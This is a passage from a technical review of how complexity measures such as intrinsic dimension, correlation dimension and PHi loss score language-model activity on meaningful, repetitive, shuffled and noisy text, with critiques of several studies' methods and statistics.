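Shuffling changes the order of a text but keeps every token. Viswanathan and colleagues cut prompts of 1,024 tokens into equal blocks and shuffled the blocks. Blocks of 256 tokens leave nearly all sentences intact, blocks of four leave short phrases, and blocks of one leave no order. They compared the shuffled prompts with the originals using BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. BLEU was 0.99 for blocks of 256, 0.86 for blocks of 16, 0.42 for blocks of four and 0.03 for single tokens.

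They tested all the block sizes on one prompt, taken from a scientific paper, in Llama 3 8B. The prompt's intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and the peak rose as the shuffling became finer. They then compared the original and fully shuffled versions of all 2,244 prompts, and the shuffled versions again had a higher peak on average. A few prompts tested in Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B gave similar results.

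Llama's input vectors contain no information about position, so a prompt and its shuffled version start as the same cloud of points. The later layers must create the shuffled prompt's extra dimensions by mixing in information from its disordered context.

Viswanathan and colleagues also replaced between 10 and 100 per cent of the words in Wikipedia passages with unrelated ones. The average intrinsic dimension rose with the share of replaced words and levelled off once that share reached around 40 to 60 per cent. The gaps were largest in layers 3 to 9 and 19 to 29 of Llama's 32 layers. But Skean and colleagues found that the deeper layers of Pythia-410M were fairly insensitive to random tokens. Either intrinsic dimension is sensitive to changes in the later layers that don't affect matrix-based entropy, or the two models differ. Applying both measures to the same model would show which explanation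 is right.

### The link to next-token loss

Among the 2,244 unshuffled prompts, those with a higher next-token loss tended to have a higher intrinsic dimension in all four models that Viswanathan and colleagues tested. The correlation appeared in the early layers, although the loss depends on predictions that the model makes only after the last layer. In OPT 6.7B, the rank correlation reached 0.73, so differences in loss account for about half of the variation in the prompts' dimension rankings.

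They explain the link by starting from the output. The last layer's hidden states determine the model's predictions, and in a simple case, predictions that vary in more dimensions are also more uncertain. Suppose the predictions are spread evenly over all the ways of dividing probability among D tokens. Using natural logarithms, their average entropy is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D

which is 1.93 for ten tokens and 2.60 for twenty. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general proof for real models, and it is easy to imagine an exception. A model that predicted a different token at every position, each time with near certainty, would need many dimensions but would have almost no uncertainty.

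Where the link does hold, intrinsic dimension shares the weakness of the loss, which is low for repetition and high for noise.

The intrinsic dimensions of all the layers together may contain more information than this. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise malicious prompts from the intrinsic dimension at each layer of Llama, and it was 90 to 94 per cent accurate on three collections of prompts. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, it was 92 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for a classifier based on the uncertainty of each layer's provisional predictions. However, the classifier based on uncertainty was far better on shorter prompts from the same collection, so it is unclear how much the intrinsic dimension adds.

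### Correlation dimension

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, scored a model's predictions instead of its hidden states. For each position in a text, they put the log-probabilities of every possible next token into a vector. They counted the pairs of positions whose vectors lie within a certain distance of each other. The correlation dimension describes how fast this count grows with the distance. The dimension is 1 if doubling the distance doubles the count, and 6.5 if doubling the distance multiplies the count by about 90.

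Because it uses only the output, the measure gives no profile across layers.

In the main results, randomly shuffled text again scored highest, typically above 10. Well-trained models gave an average of around 6.5 for 60 long articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and computer code scored about 5. In a direct comparison, explicit repetition scored 1.83 and the articles scored 6.27. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also generated strings of zeros and ones from an artificial grammar with adjustable randomness. The dimension was close to zero for the most predictable strings and above 10 when the grammar's choices were close to fair coin tosses.

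Yet correlation dimension does not simply follow the loss. Across the 60 articles, its correlation with perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was −0.01 in Qwen2.5-32B. Viswanathan and colleagues found a strong link with the loss, but their prompts came from a collection with 22 sources, while the encyclopedia articles are all academic prose. A link that depends on large differences between kinds of text could easily vanish in such a uniform collection. The two studies also used different measures, and correlation dimension is computed only from the output.

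In another experiment, Du and Tanaka-Ishii left the articles unchanged and limited how much of the preceding text three small models could use. The dimension was about 3 with one earlier token, rose to about 8 with 32 tokens, and then fell to about 6.5 with longer contexts. More context improves a model's predictions throughout, so neither the loss nor the randomness of the text can explain this rise and fall. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that a little context reveals more variation, and that a longer context lets the model detect that some of it is redundant.

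One of the articles contains a long list of obscure scholars. Two models, Falcon3-7B and Falcon3-10B, completed the list correctly, and the article's correlation dimension was 6.68 and 8.49 in these models. Five others generated false names, and their scores for the article were between 3.14 and 4.42, well below their averages for the whole collection. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that recalling the names draws on long-range dependencies. A simpler explanation is that a model that has memorised the names makes a different, confident prediction for each one, whereas a model that hasn't makes similar, uncertain predictions throughout. This is the exception imagined earlier, with many dimensions but little uncertainty. The high scores also weaken the case for using correlation dimension as a measure of richness, because reciting memorised names is trivial processing.

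In a different test, Du and Tanaka-Ishii collected ten normal answers to each of twenty general questions and had GPT-4o write deliberately bad ones. They scored all the answers with Falcon3-10B, and the scores fell in the desired order.

| Answers | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |

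All three kinds of bad answer scored significantly lower than the normal ones, even though the incoherent answers were harder to predict. Shuffled text, by contrast, scored higher than normal text. The results probably differ because GPT-4o's incoherent answers were not very random, since their perplexity was only slightly higher than that of the normal answers. The test shows that a text can make less sense without scoring higher, but it does not show how noise affects the score.

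### Six kinds of corruption

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared several kinds of noise in four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They corrupted 5, 30 or 50 per cent of each of 300 Wikipedia passages by inserting random characters, imitating typing errors, substituting random tokens, random words or synonyms, or shuffling a stretch of tokens. They cut every input to 128 tokens.

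In GPT-2, random tokens raised the intrinsic dimension most, while random characters and typing errors lowered it in the early layers at higher corruption rates. All three made the text much harder to predict. With half of the text corrupted, the smallest GPT-2's average loss rose from 3.9 to 10.2 for random tokens, 7.0 for typing errors and 6.7 for random characters. Intrinsic dimension can therefore fall even as a text becomes noisier and harder to predict.

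The way models divide text into tokens probably explains much of this. A misspelt word is rarely in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into short fragments. There are fewer different fragments than words, so the same ones recur, and their hidden states in the early layers are alike. The loss supports this explanation. With random characters, it was 7.2 at 30 per cent corruption but 6.7 at 50 per cent, as expected if the input were becoming a stream of familiar fragments.

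At 30 per cent corruption, random characters and typing errors raised the intrinsic dimension in the early layers more in Qwen2.5 than in GPT-2, although the trends in later layers were broadly similar. Chan and colleagues did not test whether the tokenizer, the architecture or the training caused this difference, and they caution that their intrinsic-dimension results are descriptive.

Tokens chosen to make GPT-2's loss as high as possible raised both the loss and the intrinsic dimension more than random tokens inserted at the same positions. Within one model and one kind of corruption, intrinsic dimension seems to rise with the loss. This relation does not hold across models. Random tokens raised the loss less in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen2.5 models, but changed the intrinsic dimension more.

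### One point for each text

In all these experiments, each point in the cloud represents one token, or the model's prediction at one position. When each point represents a whole text instead, researchers often use the hidden state of the last token, because it is the only one that can depend on the entire text.

With this method, Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling had the opposite effect. They took a 20-token passage from each of their 2,244 prompts and recorded the last hidden state in Llama before and after shuffling the passage. Intrinsic dimension had a more prominent peak for the original passages than for the shuffled ones. This agrees with earlier work by Emily Cheng and colleagues, who found that shuffled texts have a lower dimension when each text is treated as one point.

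Viswanathan and colleagues' explanation is hard to follow. They argue that the last tokens of shuffled passages share less meaning, which lowers the dimension, but they also say that a lack of shared meaning raises it among the tokens of a single prompt. Another possible explanation is that Llama extracts little from a shuffled passage beyond its last few tokens and its general vocabulary. Real passages also differ in grammar, subject and what comes next, which would give the model more ways to tell them apart. Nobody has tested this second explanation against the alternatives.

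The relation between dimension and loss is also less stable when each text is one point. Viswanathan and colleagues compare three earlier results. For OPT 6.7B, the rank correlation was 0.51 with one estimator and 0.13 with another. For a mixture of models and text collections, with a wider neighbourhood around each point, it was −0.46. Only the correlation of 0.51 was statistically significant.

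Randomness can still raise the score if it makes the texts more different from one another. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) had language models write many variations of a medical text and represented each variation by a single vector. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its next token. As it rose from 0.6 to 1.4, the intrinsic dimension of the collection of vectors increased from 4 to 32 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 10 to 21 for Mistral-7B.

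Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, studied finer differences in structure, representing each sentence as one point. They built pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, one of which linguists consider more complex, and tested them in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. As a reference, they used the layers where ordinary text reaches its highest intrinsic dimension.

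In the first set, the simpler sentences join clauses with "and", as in "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The complex sentences use "that", which places each clause inside the one before. Both kinds had similar intrinsic dimensions in the early layers, but the complex sentences had higher ones from around the landmark onward.

The next set compared "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" with "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". People find the second sentence harder because another clause separates the subject from its verb. The harder sentence scored higher in the layers before the landmark. In the layers after it, the difference reversed in four of the six models and disappeared in the other two.

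The last set contained sentences such as "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", in which either person could have given birth. These tended to score slightly higher than sentences with only one plausible reading.

This seems to be better evidence of a link with rich processing than any comparison with noise, because every sentence is grammatical and the pairs are closely matched. But the more complex sentences also had a higher loss per token in all six models, so the scores may partly reflect how surprising the sentences were. Surprise alone cannot explain why the difference in dimension appears, disappears and sometimes changes sign across layers, since a sentence has the same loss whichever layer one examines. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the sign changes because of sentence structure, as the last word of the easier sentence is inside the nested clause and the last word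 of the harder one is not.

### The results compared

The table includes the studies that tested repetition or disorder.

| Study and measure | One point for each | Does real text score above repetition? | Does real text score above disordered text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues, matrix-based entropy | Token | Yes, most clearly in the middle layers | No for random tokens in the first layers; smaller effect in deeper layers |
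| Viswanathan and colleagues, intrinsic dimension | Token | Not tested | No for shuffled text or random words; the gap for random words is largest in early-middle and late layers |
| Viswanathan and colleagues, intrinsic dimension | Text | Not tested | Yes for shuffled text, at the peak in the early to middle layers |
| Du and Tanaka-Ishii, correlation dimension | Position in the text (output only) | Yes | No for shuffled text; yes for incoherent answers by GPT-4o |
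| Chan and colleagues, intrinsic dimension | Token | Not tested | No for random tokens in GPT-2; for random characters in the early layers, yes in GPT-2 and no in Qwen2.5 |

None of these studies reported scores at every layer of one model for real, repeated, shuffled and random text of equal length, so the answers come from different models and measures. The result for repetition is the most consistent, but it comes from only two measures. It is also the easiest to get, because repetitive text gives a model little variation to respond to.

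### Is there a reversal like the one in brains?

The film study scored how brain activity varied during one stimulus. The closest equivalent in a language model is a score for the tokens of one text. Shuffled and random text usually score higher than real text on this measure, the reverse of the order in the brain. The deeper layers of Pythia-410M were less sensitive to random tokens than the first layers, which might be a weak counterpart of how the brain loses the differences between noise frames. But Skean and colleagues do not report that noise scored below real text in any layer.

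A plausible reason for this difference is that a viewer doesn't need to tell frames of visual noise apart, whereas a language model learns to predict exact tokens. If it treated all random tokens alike, its predictions would be worse whenever a random passage recurred.

The still-image experiment is a better match for the method with one point per text, because it compared the responses to different images. Natural images evoked more varied responses than artificial ones, and the last hidden states of real passages similarly varied in more dimensions than those of shuffled passages. This is the closest result in these studies to the brain result. Shuffling keeps all the tokens, so vocabulary cannot explain the difference between real and shuffled passages.

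*Hidden Holes* (2024) also found higher scores for natural text, but in recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. It measured perforation, a score based on the holes in a cloud of hidden states. Perforation rose considerably as networks trained on natural languages, but stayed near zero in networks trained on synthetic text. Transformers did not show this difference. The study compared networks with different training, whereas the brain experiments changed only the stimulus.

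Shuffled passages are only mild noise, because they still contain words that belong together. A collection of passages made of random tokens would be a stricter test. The temperature experiment gives a reason to expect a different result, since random passages share no vocabulary or subject. If their last hidden states still varied in fewer dimensions than those of real passages, the resemblance to the brain would be much closer.

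## Can one measure score both repetition and noise low?

Lempel-Ziv complexity, intrinsic dimension and similar measures count variety in a model's activity whether or not that variety is useful to the model. PHi ("prediction of hidden states") loss is meant to count only information that is both new and useful. Herrmann and colleagues reasoned that repetition would then score low because it contains nothing new, and noise would too, because it contains nothing useful.

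### An extra layer in the network

The method inserts a layer partway through the network. The layers below it compute a hidden state for each token as usual, and the new layer replaces each hidden state with a reconstruction. The layers above receive only the reconstructions, so all the information they use to predict the next token must pass through the new layer.

The new layer has three parts. An encoder turns the hidden state hₜ at token t into a probability distribution over a second vector zₜ, the latent state. The encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in zₜ, and the layer draws the number at random from the corresponding bell curve. A decoder turns the drawn numbers back into a hidden state. A predictor produces its own distribution for zₜ using only the latent states of earlier tokens. In these experiments, the encoder and decoder are linear maps and the predictor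 is a single transformer layer.

The PHi loss at token t compares the two distributions:

PHi loss = KL( encoder's distribution given hₜ ‖ predictor's distribution given z₁, …, zₜ₋₁ )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average number of extra nats needed to describe zₜ with a code designed for the predictor's distribution instead of the encoder's. A nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical.

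For a single number, suppose the encoder gives the mean m and the standard deviation s, and the predictor gives m₀ and s₀. The divergence is then

ln(s₀/s) + (s² + (m − m₀)²) / (2s₀²) − 1/2

Suppose the predictor gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the encoder gives the same values, the PHi loss is 0. If the encoder gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss is 2.32 nats. If it gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss is 0.32 nats. Some information passes in this last case even though the predicted mean is right, because the encoder is more precise than the predictor. A text's score is its average PHi loss per token.

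PHi loss depends on how good the predictor is. A stronger predictor would find regularities that a single transformer layer misses, and the loss would drop. On average, PHi loss is therefore an upper bound on the new information in the latent states.

### Why noise drops out

Training minimises the sum of the next-token loss and the PHi loss. Information about a token raises the PHi loss if earlier latent states could not predict it. Such information can reduce the sum only if it lowers the next-token loss later.

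After a random token, the hidden state contains information about which token it was. Including this information in the latent state would make the latent state unpredictable without improving any later prediction, so training pushes the encoder to leave it out. In a long repetition, the latent states are easy to predict, so they add almost nothing to the measure. When a text follows an unfamiliar rule, storing the rule makes the latent states harder to predict but improves the prediction each time the rule applies.

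A score based on how predictable the raw hidden states are would count any random drift in them as new information. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) describes a hidden state with two parts. One contains everything the network needs to predict the next token, while the other drifts at random and has no effect on the output. Such a network can predict tokens as well as possible, yet no predictor could forecast its full hidden state. In the PHi method, training encourages the encoder to remove this drift.

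The trade-off between the two losses also depends on whether the divergence is summed or averaged over the latent state. In the networks they trained from scratch, Herrmann and colleagues averaged it over the state's 768 numbers, so one nat of stored information added only 1/768 as much to the total loss as one nat of next-token loss. The encoder should still discard pure noise at this low weight, because noise doesn't help prediction at all, but it can keep details that help only slightly. The score therefore depends on how the researcher weights the two losses, and scores from networks with different settings are not directly comparable.

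### Memorised, new and random sequences

Herrmann and colleagues first tested PHi loss on the four kinds of sequence for which next-token loss failed to isolate the rich case. They trained two networks on an equal mixture of all four. One was a 12-layer transformer with the new layer after the sixth. The other was an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. It had two layers, with the new layer between them.

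Two of the tasks used rules in the form of probabilistic finite automata, a set-up that Herrmann and colleagues took from earlier work on learning artificial languages. An automaton consists of states connected by arrows, each labelled with a token. Generating an example means starting in a random state and repeatedly choosing one of the current state's outgoing arrows at random, writing down its token, and moving to the state it points to. Each sequence contained 10 to 20 examples of 10 to 50 tokens each, all from the same automaton.

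There were only ten memorised automata, so the network just had to recognise which one it was seeing, which takes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. For the new automata, it had to work out the states and arrows from the examples. The remaining tasks used ten fixed snippets and random tokens.

In both networks, PHi loss was significantly higher for the new automata than for the other three tasks. Random tokens had a low PHi loss despite their high next-token loss. PHi loss therefore ranked both memorised and random material at the bottom, which Lempel-Ziv complexity and the other simple measures cannot do.

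The test favoured the method in one respect, because about a quarter of the training sequences were random, which gave the encoder plenty of opportunity to learn that this kind of noise is useless. A network given an unfamiliar kind of noise would not have had this training.

In examples that Herrmann and colleagues show token by token, the high PHi values for new automata appear mostly in the later parts of the sequence. If the score reflected only how much the network had to learn about the automaton, we would expect it to be highest early on, when everything about the automaton is still unknown. Perhaps the network has too little evidence at first to store anything useful, but Herrmann and colleagues do not test this.

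### Automata of different sizes

Automata also allow a finer test, because one can calculate how much there is to learn about each one. An automaton with n states and m arrows that uses v tokens from a vocabulary of V has a description length, in bits, of

C = log₂ (number of ways to choose v tokens from V) + m × (2 log₂ n + log₂ v)

The first term specifies which tokens the automaton uses. The second gives each arrow's starting state, end state and token. For example, an automaton with four states, eight arrows and four tokens from a vocabulary of sixteen takes 11 + 8 × (4 + 2), or about 59 bits. One with eight states, 24 arrows and all sixteen tokens takes 24 × (6 + 4), or 240 bits. The formula somewhat overstates the complexity, since renumbering the states or reordering the arrows does not change the sequences. Still, it gives a scale that does not rely on anyone's judgement of what is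 interesting, which is not possible with films or Wikipedia passages.

Larger automata also tend to be harder to predict, even for someone who knows them perfectly, so their next-token loss is higher. To separate the two effects, Herrmann and colleagues trained a transformer only on new automata and tested it on 1,000 others. The partial correlation between PHi loss and description length, which removes what average next-token loss can explain, was 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.43). They also grouped tokens by next-token loss and found that, within each group, tokens from more complex automata had a higher PHi loss.

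A correlation of 0.37 is clear evidence of a link, but it means that PHi loss accounts for only about 14 per cent of the remaining variation in complexity. PHi loss can therefore be used to compare averages over many automata, but not to tell how complex a particular one is.

### Five kinds of text in Llama

Herrmann and colleagues ran a test on an existing language model, Llama 3.2 3B. They kept its weights fixed and trained only the inserted layer, on a mixture of web text and maths problems. They trained this layer separately at fourteen depths, once after every second layer of the 28-layer model.

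The test used a small set of texts, the same boring and interesting examples that next-token loss had failed to separate. The trivial tasks were five prompts, such as listing the dates in January 2025 with their weekdays or repeating the string RJGHDTSL 64 times. The set also included three licences and the openings of ten stories and books. The shuffled words came from web texts, and the code came from a single collection for processing music.

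When the extra layer was inserted after layers 18 to 24, PHi loss was higher for literature and code than for the trivial tasks, the licences and the shuffled words. The low score for shuffled words is more impressive here than in the networks trained from scratch, because the encoder had trained on ordinary text, where most words help predict later ones. Presumably Llama's lower layers had extracted little information from the shuffled words for the encoder to pass on. But repetition was only one of the five trivial prompts, and Herrmann and colleagues do not report its score separately.

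They chose these layers, by what they call a heuristic, partly because the texts separated best there, so results on the same texts are not independent evidence that the choice was right. The automata are a fairer check. With the new layer after layer 20, Llama again had a higher PHi loss for more complex automata at most levels of next-token loss.

When the inserted layer was near the bottom of the model, PHi loss was very low but next-token loss rose sharply. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this to posterior collapse, in which the encoder produces nearly the same distribution for every token. The predictor can then match that distribution easily, but the layers above receive almost no information about the text. Hong proves a general version of this, measuring the error as a squared distance instead of a KL divergence. A constant latent state is perfectly predictable, but a network that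 receives nothing else can only predict the next token from overall frequencies.

A low PHi loss is therefore meaningful only if the network still predicts text about as well as it did before. When training from scratch, Herrmann and colleagues added a third term to the objective to prevent collapse. For Llama, they left that term out and relied on the later layers, where the inserted layer had little effect on next-token loss.

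### Copying a random sequence

PHi loss fails to score noise low when a random sequence occurs twice. Herrmann and colleagues added a task in which every snippet was random and previously unseen, but appeared twice in the same text. The transformer's next-token loss was low on the second copy. To predict that copy, the transformer had to pass the whole snippet through the inserted layer the first time, and its PHi loss was high, though still significantly lower than for new automata.

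A rough calculation shows how the score depends on repetition. A random sequence of 20 tokens from an alphabet of 16 contains 80 bits, more than the description of the small automaton above. If the sequence appears twice, an ideal network stores 80 bits over 40 tokens, or 2 bits per token. If it appears ten times, the same 80 bits are spread over 200 tokens, or 0.4 bits per token. The score also falls if most of the random tokens never recur, provided the network can tell which ones it will need. The score per token is highest when there are equal amounts of new and copied material, the ratio Herrmann and colleagues tested.

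PHi loss can be low for a string that repeats 64 times and high for one that repeats once, although both require only copying. Sophistication would be low for both because it does not count the content of the string. A network that predicts one token at a time has to store that content for later predictions, and PHi loss does not distinguish between stored bits that describe a rule and stored bits that describe a meaningless string.

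The low score for random tokens depends partly on the network's training data. Until a random sequence starts to repeat, the network can't distinguish it from one that won't. If random sequences often recurred in training, the network may learn to store every random sequence in case it recurs, which could raise the score.

The LSTM showed no clear cluster of copied tokens with high PHi loss, probably because LSTMs are bad at copying. If it did not store the snippets, they would not have raised its PHi loss. A low score can mean that there is nothing worth computing in a text or that the network failed to do the computation, and only the network's next-token loss can help distinguish the two.

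### New information and computation

The predictor in the PHi method does not receive the current token, so anything useful and unexpected in that token raises the score, even if the network only stores it. For example, a name raises the score when a story first mentions it, because later sentences will use it, but storing the name takes no elaborate processing.

In *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025), Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues tried to separate new information from computation by also giving PHi loss's predictor the current token. Anything it still failed to predict would have to come from the processing in the layers below. The change did not make PHi loss any better at telling new automata from the trivial tasks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also uses a predictor that receives the current token, but to improve training rather than to measure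 complexity.

They also proposed a replacement, multiple token divergence, which needs no inserted layer. A small module of one transformer block predicts the same next token as the full model. It receives the current token and the full model's final hidden state from the previous step, but not the result of the full model's processing of the current token. The score is the KL divergence of the full model's prediction from the module's. A low score means that the full model's additional processing made little difference to the prediction.

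Repetition and noise should both score low on this measure. In a long repetition, the module and the full model both predict the next token with near certainty. With random tokens, the best either can do is spread its prediction over the whole vocabulary. The two predictions agree in both cases, so the divergence is close to zero.

In networks trained from scratch, eight times for each version, the divergence was high for new automata and consistently low for the other four tasks, including copying. Copying probably scored low because a transformer block can look back at earlier tokens, so the module can copy too. The divergence had a partial correlation of 0.524 with the complexity of the automata, with a confidence interval of 0.480 to 0.565. The original PHi loss was also high for new automata in these networks and rose with the automata's complexity, even with the inserted layer after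 the tenth layer instead of the sixth.

The module must see the current token for this to work. Without it, the memorised automata also scored high, and the partial correlation with complexity became negative. To see why, consider the extreme case of a network trained only on random sequences and on sequences that repeat one particular token. The network needs only one bit to tell which kind it has, but that bit changes its prediction from an even spread over the vocabulary to near certainty, so a module that has not yet seen the first token makes a large error.

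The new measure also depends on an extra module. If the module is too strong, it matches the full model on everything and the score approaches zero, while a module that is too weak yields a score that provides little information beyond next-token loss. A simple pattern can also score high if it exceeds the module's capacity. And because the measure compares predictions instead of hidden states, it no longer directly measures the complexity of the network's activity. It would miss even a lot of internal work that a model could do for later use without changing its next prediction.

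The second paper criticizes PHi loss openly, even though two of its four authors, Vincent Herrmann and Jürgen Schmidhuber, also wrote the first. It describes the inserted layer as invasive, its training as potentially unstable, and the results as highly sensitive to where the layer is placed and how the losses are weighted. Other groups do not seem to have repeated the PHi experiments, so the evidence for the measure still comes from its inventors.

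### Maths problems and correct answers

Both papers also used the MATH dataset, which rates the difficulty of maths problems from 1 to 5. In Llama, difficulty had a partial correlation of 0.079 with the PHi loss of the worked solutions, again controlling for next-token loss. The confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.09 excludes zero, but the effect is tiny, accounting for about 0.6 per cent of the remaining variation. Multiple token divergence had a higher partial correlation with difficulty, 0.162, in MiMo-7B, which comes with a suitable prediction module. The difference could be due to the model as much as to the measure.

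The difficulty labels reflect what is hard for people. A level 5 problem may be easy for a language model trained on many like it, so the correlation could be low even if the measure worked perfectly.

Herrmann and colleagues also had Llama write several solutions to each of a set of grade-school problems and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. Choosing the solution with the higher PHi loss was right significantly more often than chance. But choosing the one with the lower next-token loss was right 71 per cent of the time and needed no extra layer. PHi loss still helped when the incorrect solution had the lower next-token loss, so it seems to contain some separate information. On the harder MATH problems, choosing by next-token loss was right only about 52 per cent of the time, while choosing by PHi loss was still significantly better than chance.

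The first paper suggests that a good solution should be coherent, which gives a low next-token loss, and interesting, which gives a high PHi loss. The second paper found the reverse for its own measure. In MiMo-7B, the correct solution had the lower divergence in 67.1 per cent of the MATH pairs and the lower next-token loss in 73.3 per cent. The tendency was weaker in Mistral 7B, at about 57 to 58 per cent.

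Herrmann and colleagues propose that some models tend to oversimplify their reasoning and others to overcomplicate it, so more computation helps the first kind but is a sign of trouble in the second. This is possible, but the two papers used different measures as well as different models. Calculating both scores for the same solutions from one model would show whether the conflict depends on the models. Until then, neither a high nor a low score can serve as a general sign of good reasoning.

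### What counts as interesting?

Like the film study, the comparison of five kinds of text relies on the researchers' own sorting into boring and interesting. Most people would agree with the sorting, but the two groups also differ in other ways. The interesting texts were all new to the model, as far as the researchers knew, while the boring ones were all memorised or shuffled. The result could therefore mean that PHi loss detects new text with a normal structure, even if that text requires only simple processing.

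The automata avoid this problem because they are all equally new and differ in a calculable quantity. They are also much simpler than anything in a story. Even with automata, a high score could reflect either the work of inferring the automaton or the amount there is to remember, since both increase with its size.

What counts as noise depends on the network as well as on the text. Finzi and colleagues note, in discussing epiplexity, that the same object can look random or structured depending on an observer's computing resources. Enciphered text that a model cannot decipher is noise to that model and should have a low PHi loss, whereas a model that had learned to decipher it would have something to store. This is the right behaviour for a measure of what a network does with its input, but it means that researchers cannot determine what the score should be from the text alone.

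A harder test would use new texts that require the same amount of memory but different amounts of inference. One text could introduce twenty invented names with random telephone numbers and later test recall of the numbers. The other could give clues from which the numbers can be worked out, with about as much to remember in total. If the second text scored higher, storage alone could not explain the difference. Neither paper makes this comparison.

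## Do scores taken while a model writes track its reasoning?

In most of the experiments so far, a language model read text that researchers had chosen. Researchers can also score a model's activity while it writes an answer to a problem, which it may solve well or badly. If complex activity is a sign of rich processing, scores should be higher when the model is reasoning, and perhaps higher still when it reasons correctly.

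### An index borrowed from EEG

Ugail and Howard compared five conditions in GPT-2-medium, with fifteen 256-token trials per condition. The first used prompts that called for structured reasoning, such as proving that the sum of two odd numbers is even or planning a conference. The second used prompts that called for repetition, such as "Please repeat the word 'hello' exactly 256 times". In the third, a noisy condition, the model received the reasoning prompts but picked each token almost at random from the 200 most likely. The last two conditions used the reasoning prompts with a damaged model. In one, the researchers removed 12 of the 16 attention heads (the parallel parts that perform attention) from each of the top four layers. In the other, they added random noise to the weights of those layers.

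They scored the activity of 128 units with an index that has two components. The first comes from detrended fluctuation analysis, which measures how long a signal's ups and downs persist. The analysis starts with a running total of one unit's activations, each measured relative to the unit's average. If the unit stays above its average for several tokens, the total climbs, and if it switches back and forth, the total hardly moves. They cut this total into windows of 4 tokens, fitted a straight line in each window and measured how far the total typically strayed from the line. They then repeated this with windows of 8, 16 and 32 tokens.

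The typical distance grows with the length of the window, roughly as the length raised to some power, and this power is the Hurst exponent. It is 0.5 for a long series of independent random numbers, so a window eight times as long has a distance 2.8 times as large. With an exponent of 0.7, the distance is 4.3 times as large, because highs tend to follow highs and lows tend to follow lows. Ugail and Howard averaged the exponent over all units and converted it into a score that peaks at 0.7:

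tuned exponent = exp(−(exponent − 0.7)² / 0.045)

An exponent of 0.7 gives 1, and an exponent of 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.41.

The second component is metastability, which measures how much the coordination between units changes over time. The researchers first filter each unit's activity to keep only waves that repeat about every 7 to 20 tokens. Each unit's position in its wave at a given token can then be represented by the direction of a clock hand. Averaging the 128 hands gives an arrow whose length is 1 if all the hands point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. Metastability is the standard deviation of this length over the 256 tokens.

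To combine the two components, Ugail and Howard expressed each in standard deviations from its average over all 75 trials, then took their mean. The average score over these trials is therefore 0, and a trial's score would change if the other conditions changed.

| Condition | Hurst exponent | Tuned exponent | Metastability | Composite index (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 |
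| Reasoning prompts, noise in the weights | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 |
| Reasoning prompts, attention heads removed | 0.722 | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 |
| Reasoning prompts, noisy sampling | 0.691 | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 |
| Repetition prompts | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 |

As they had hoped, reasoning scored highest, damage fell in the middle, and noise and repetition scored lowest. Most measures in earlier sections scored noise above ordinary text, so an index that scores both noise and repetition low would be an improvement.

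### Problems with the numbers

Of the four comparisons with the reasoning prompts, only the one with noisy sampling was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparisons with repetition (t = 2.48, p = 0.026 before correction) and with the damaged models were not significant.

But the statistics Ugail and Howard report are inconsistent. The difference between the reasoning and repetition prompts is 0.986, and its standard error, calculated from the two in the table, is 0.125. That gives a t of 7.9, which would be highly significant. The F statistic for the test across all five conditions is also inconsistent with the table, since it should be about 22.6 but is reported as 3.75. The quartiles for individual trials agree with the standard errors, so the mistake is probably in the tests. If so, the conditions differ more clearly than Ugail and Howard claim.

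Even a clear difference in the index could come from components that mean little. The metastability values all lie between 0.039 and 0.041, and 128 units with unrelated phases would give about 0.463/√128, or 0.041, by chance. The value for the reasoning prompts, which Ugail and Howard describe as substantial variability in synchronisation, is therefore about what uncoordinated units would produce. This may be partly because the average arrow cannot detect every kind of coordination. If two units always move in exact opposition, their arrows cancel even though the units are perfectly coordinated.

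The exponents are also closer to chance than they look. The four windows, of 4 to 32 tokens, are short for this method, which raises the exponent. For independent random numbers, the expected distances in these windows give an exponent of about 0.57 instead of 0.5. GPT-2's exponents of 0.67 to 0.72 still suggest some persistence, but they exceed chance by about a third less than a comparison with 0.5 implies.

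The low tuned exponent for repetition comes mainly from variation between trials, not from the average exponent. If every trial had the average exponent of 0.672, the tuned value would be 0.98, but the table gives 0.891. A value that low requires individual trials to lie far from 0.7, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, compared with about 0.01 for the reasoning prompts. Some repetition trials may have had exponents well above 0.7 and others well below.

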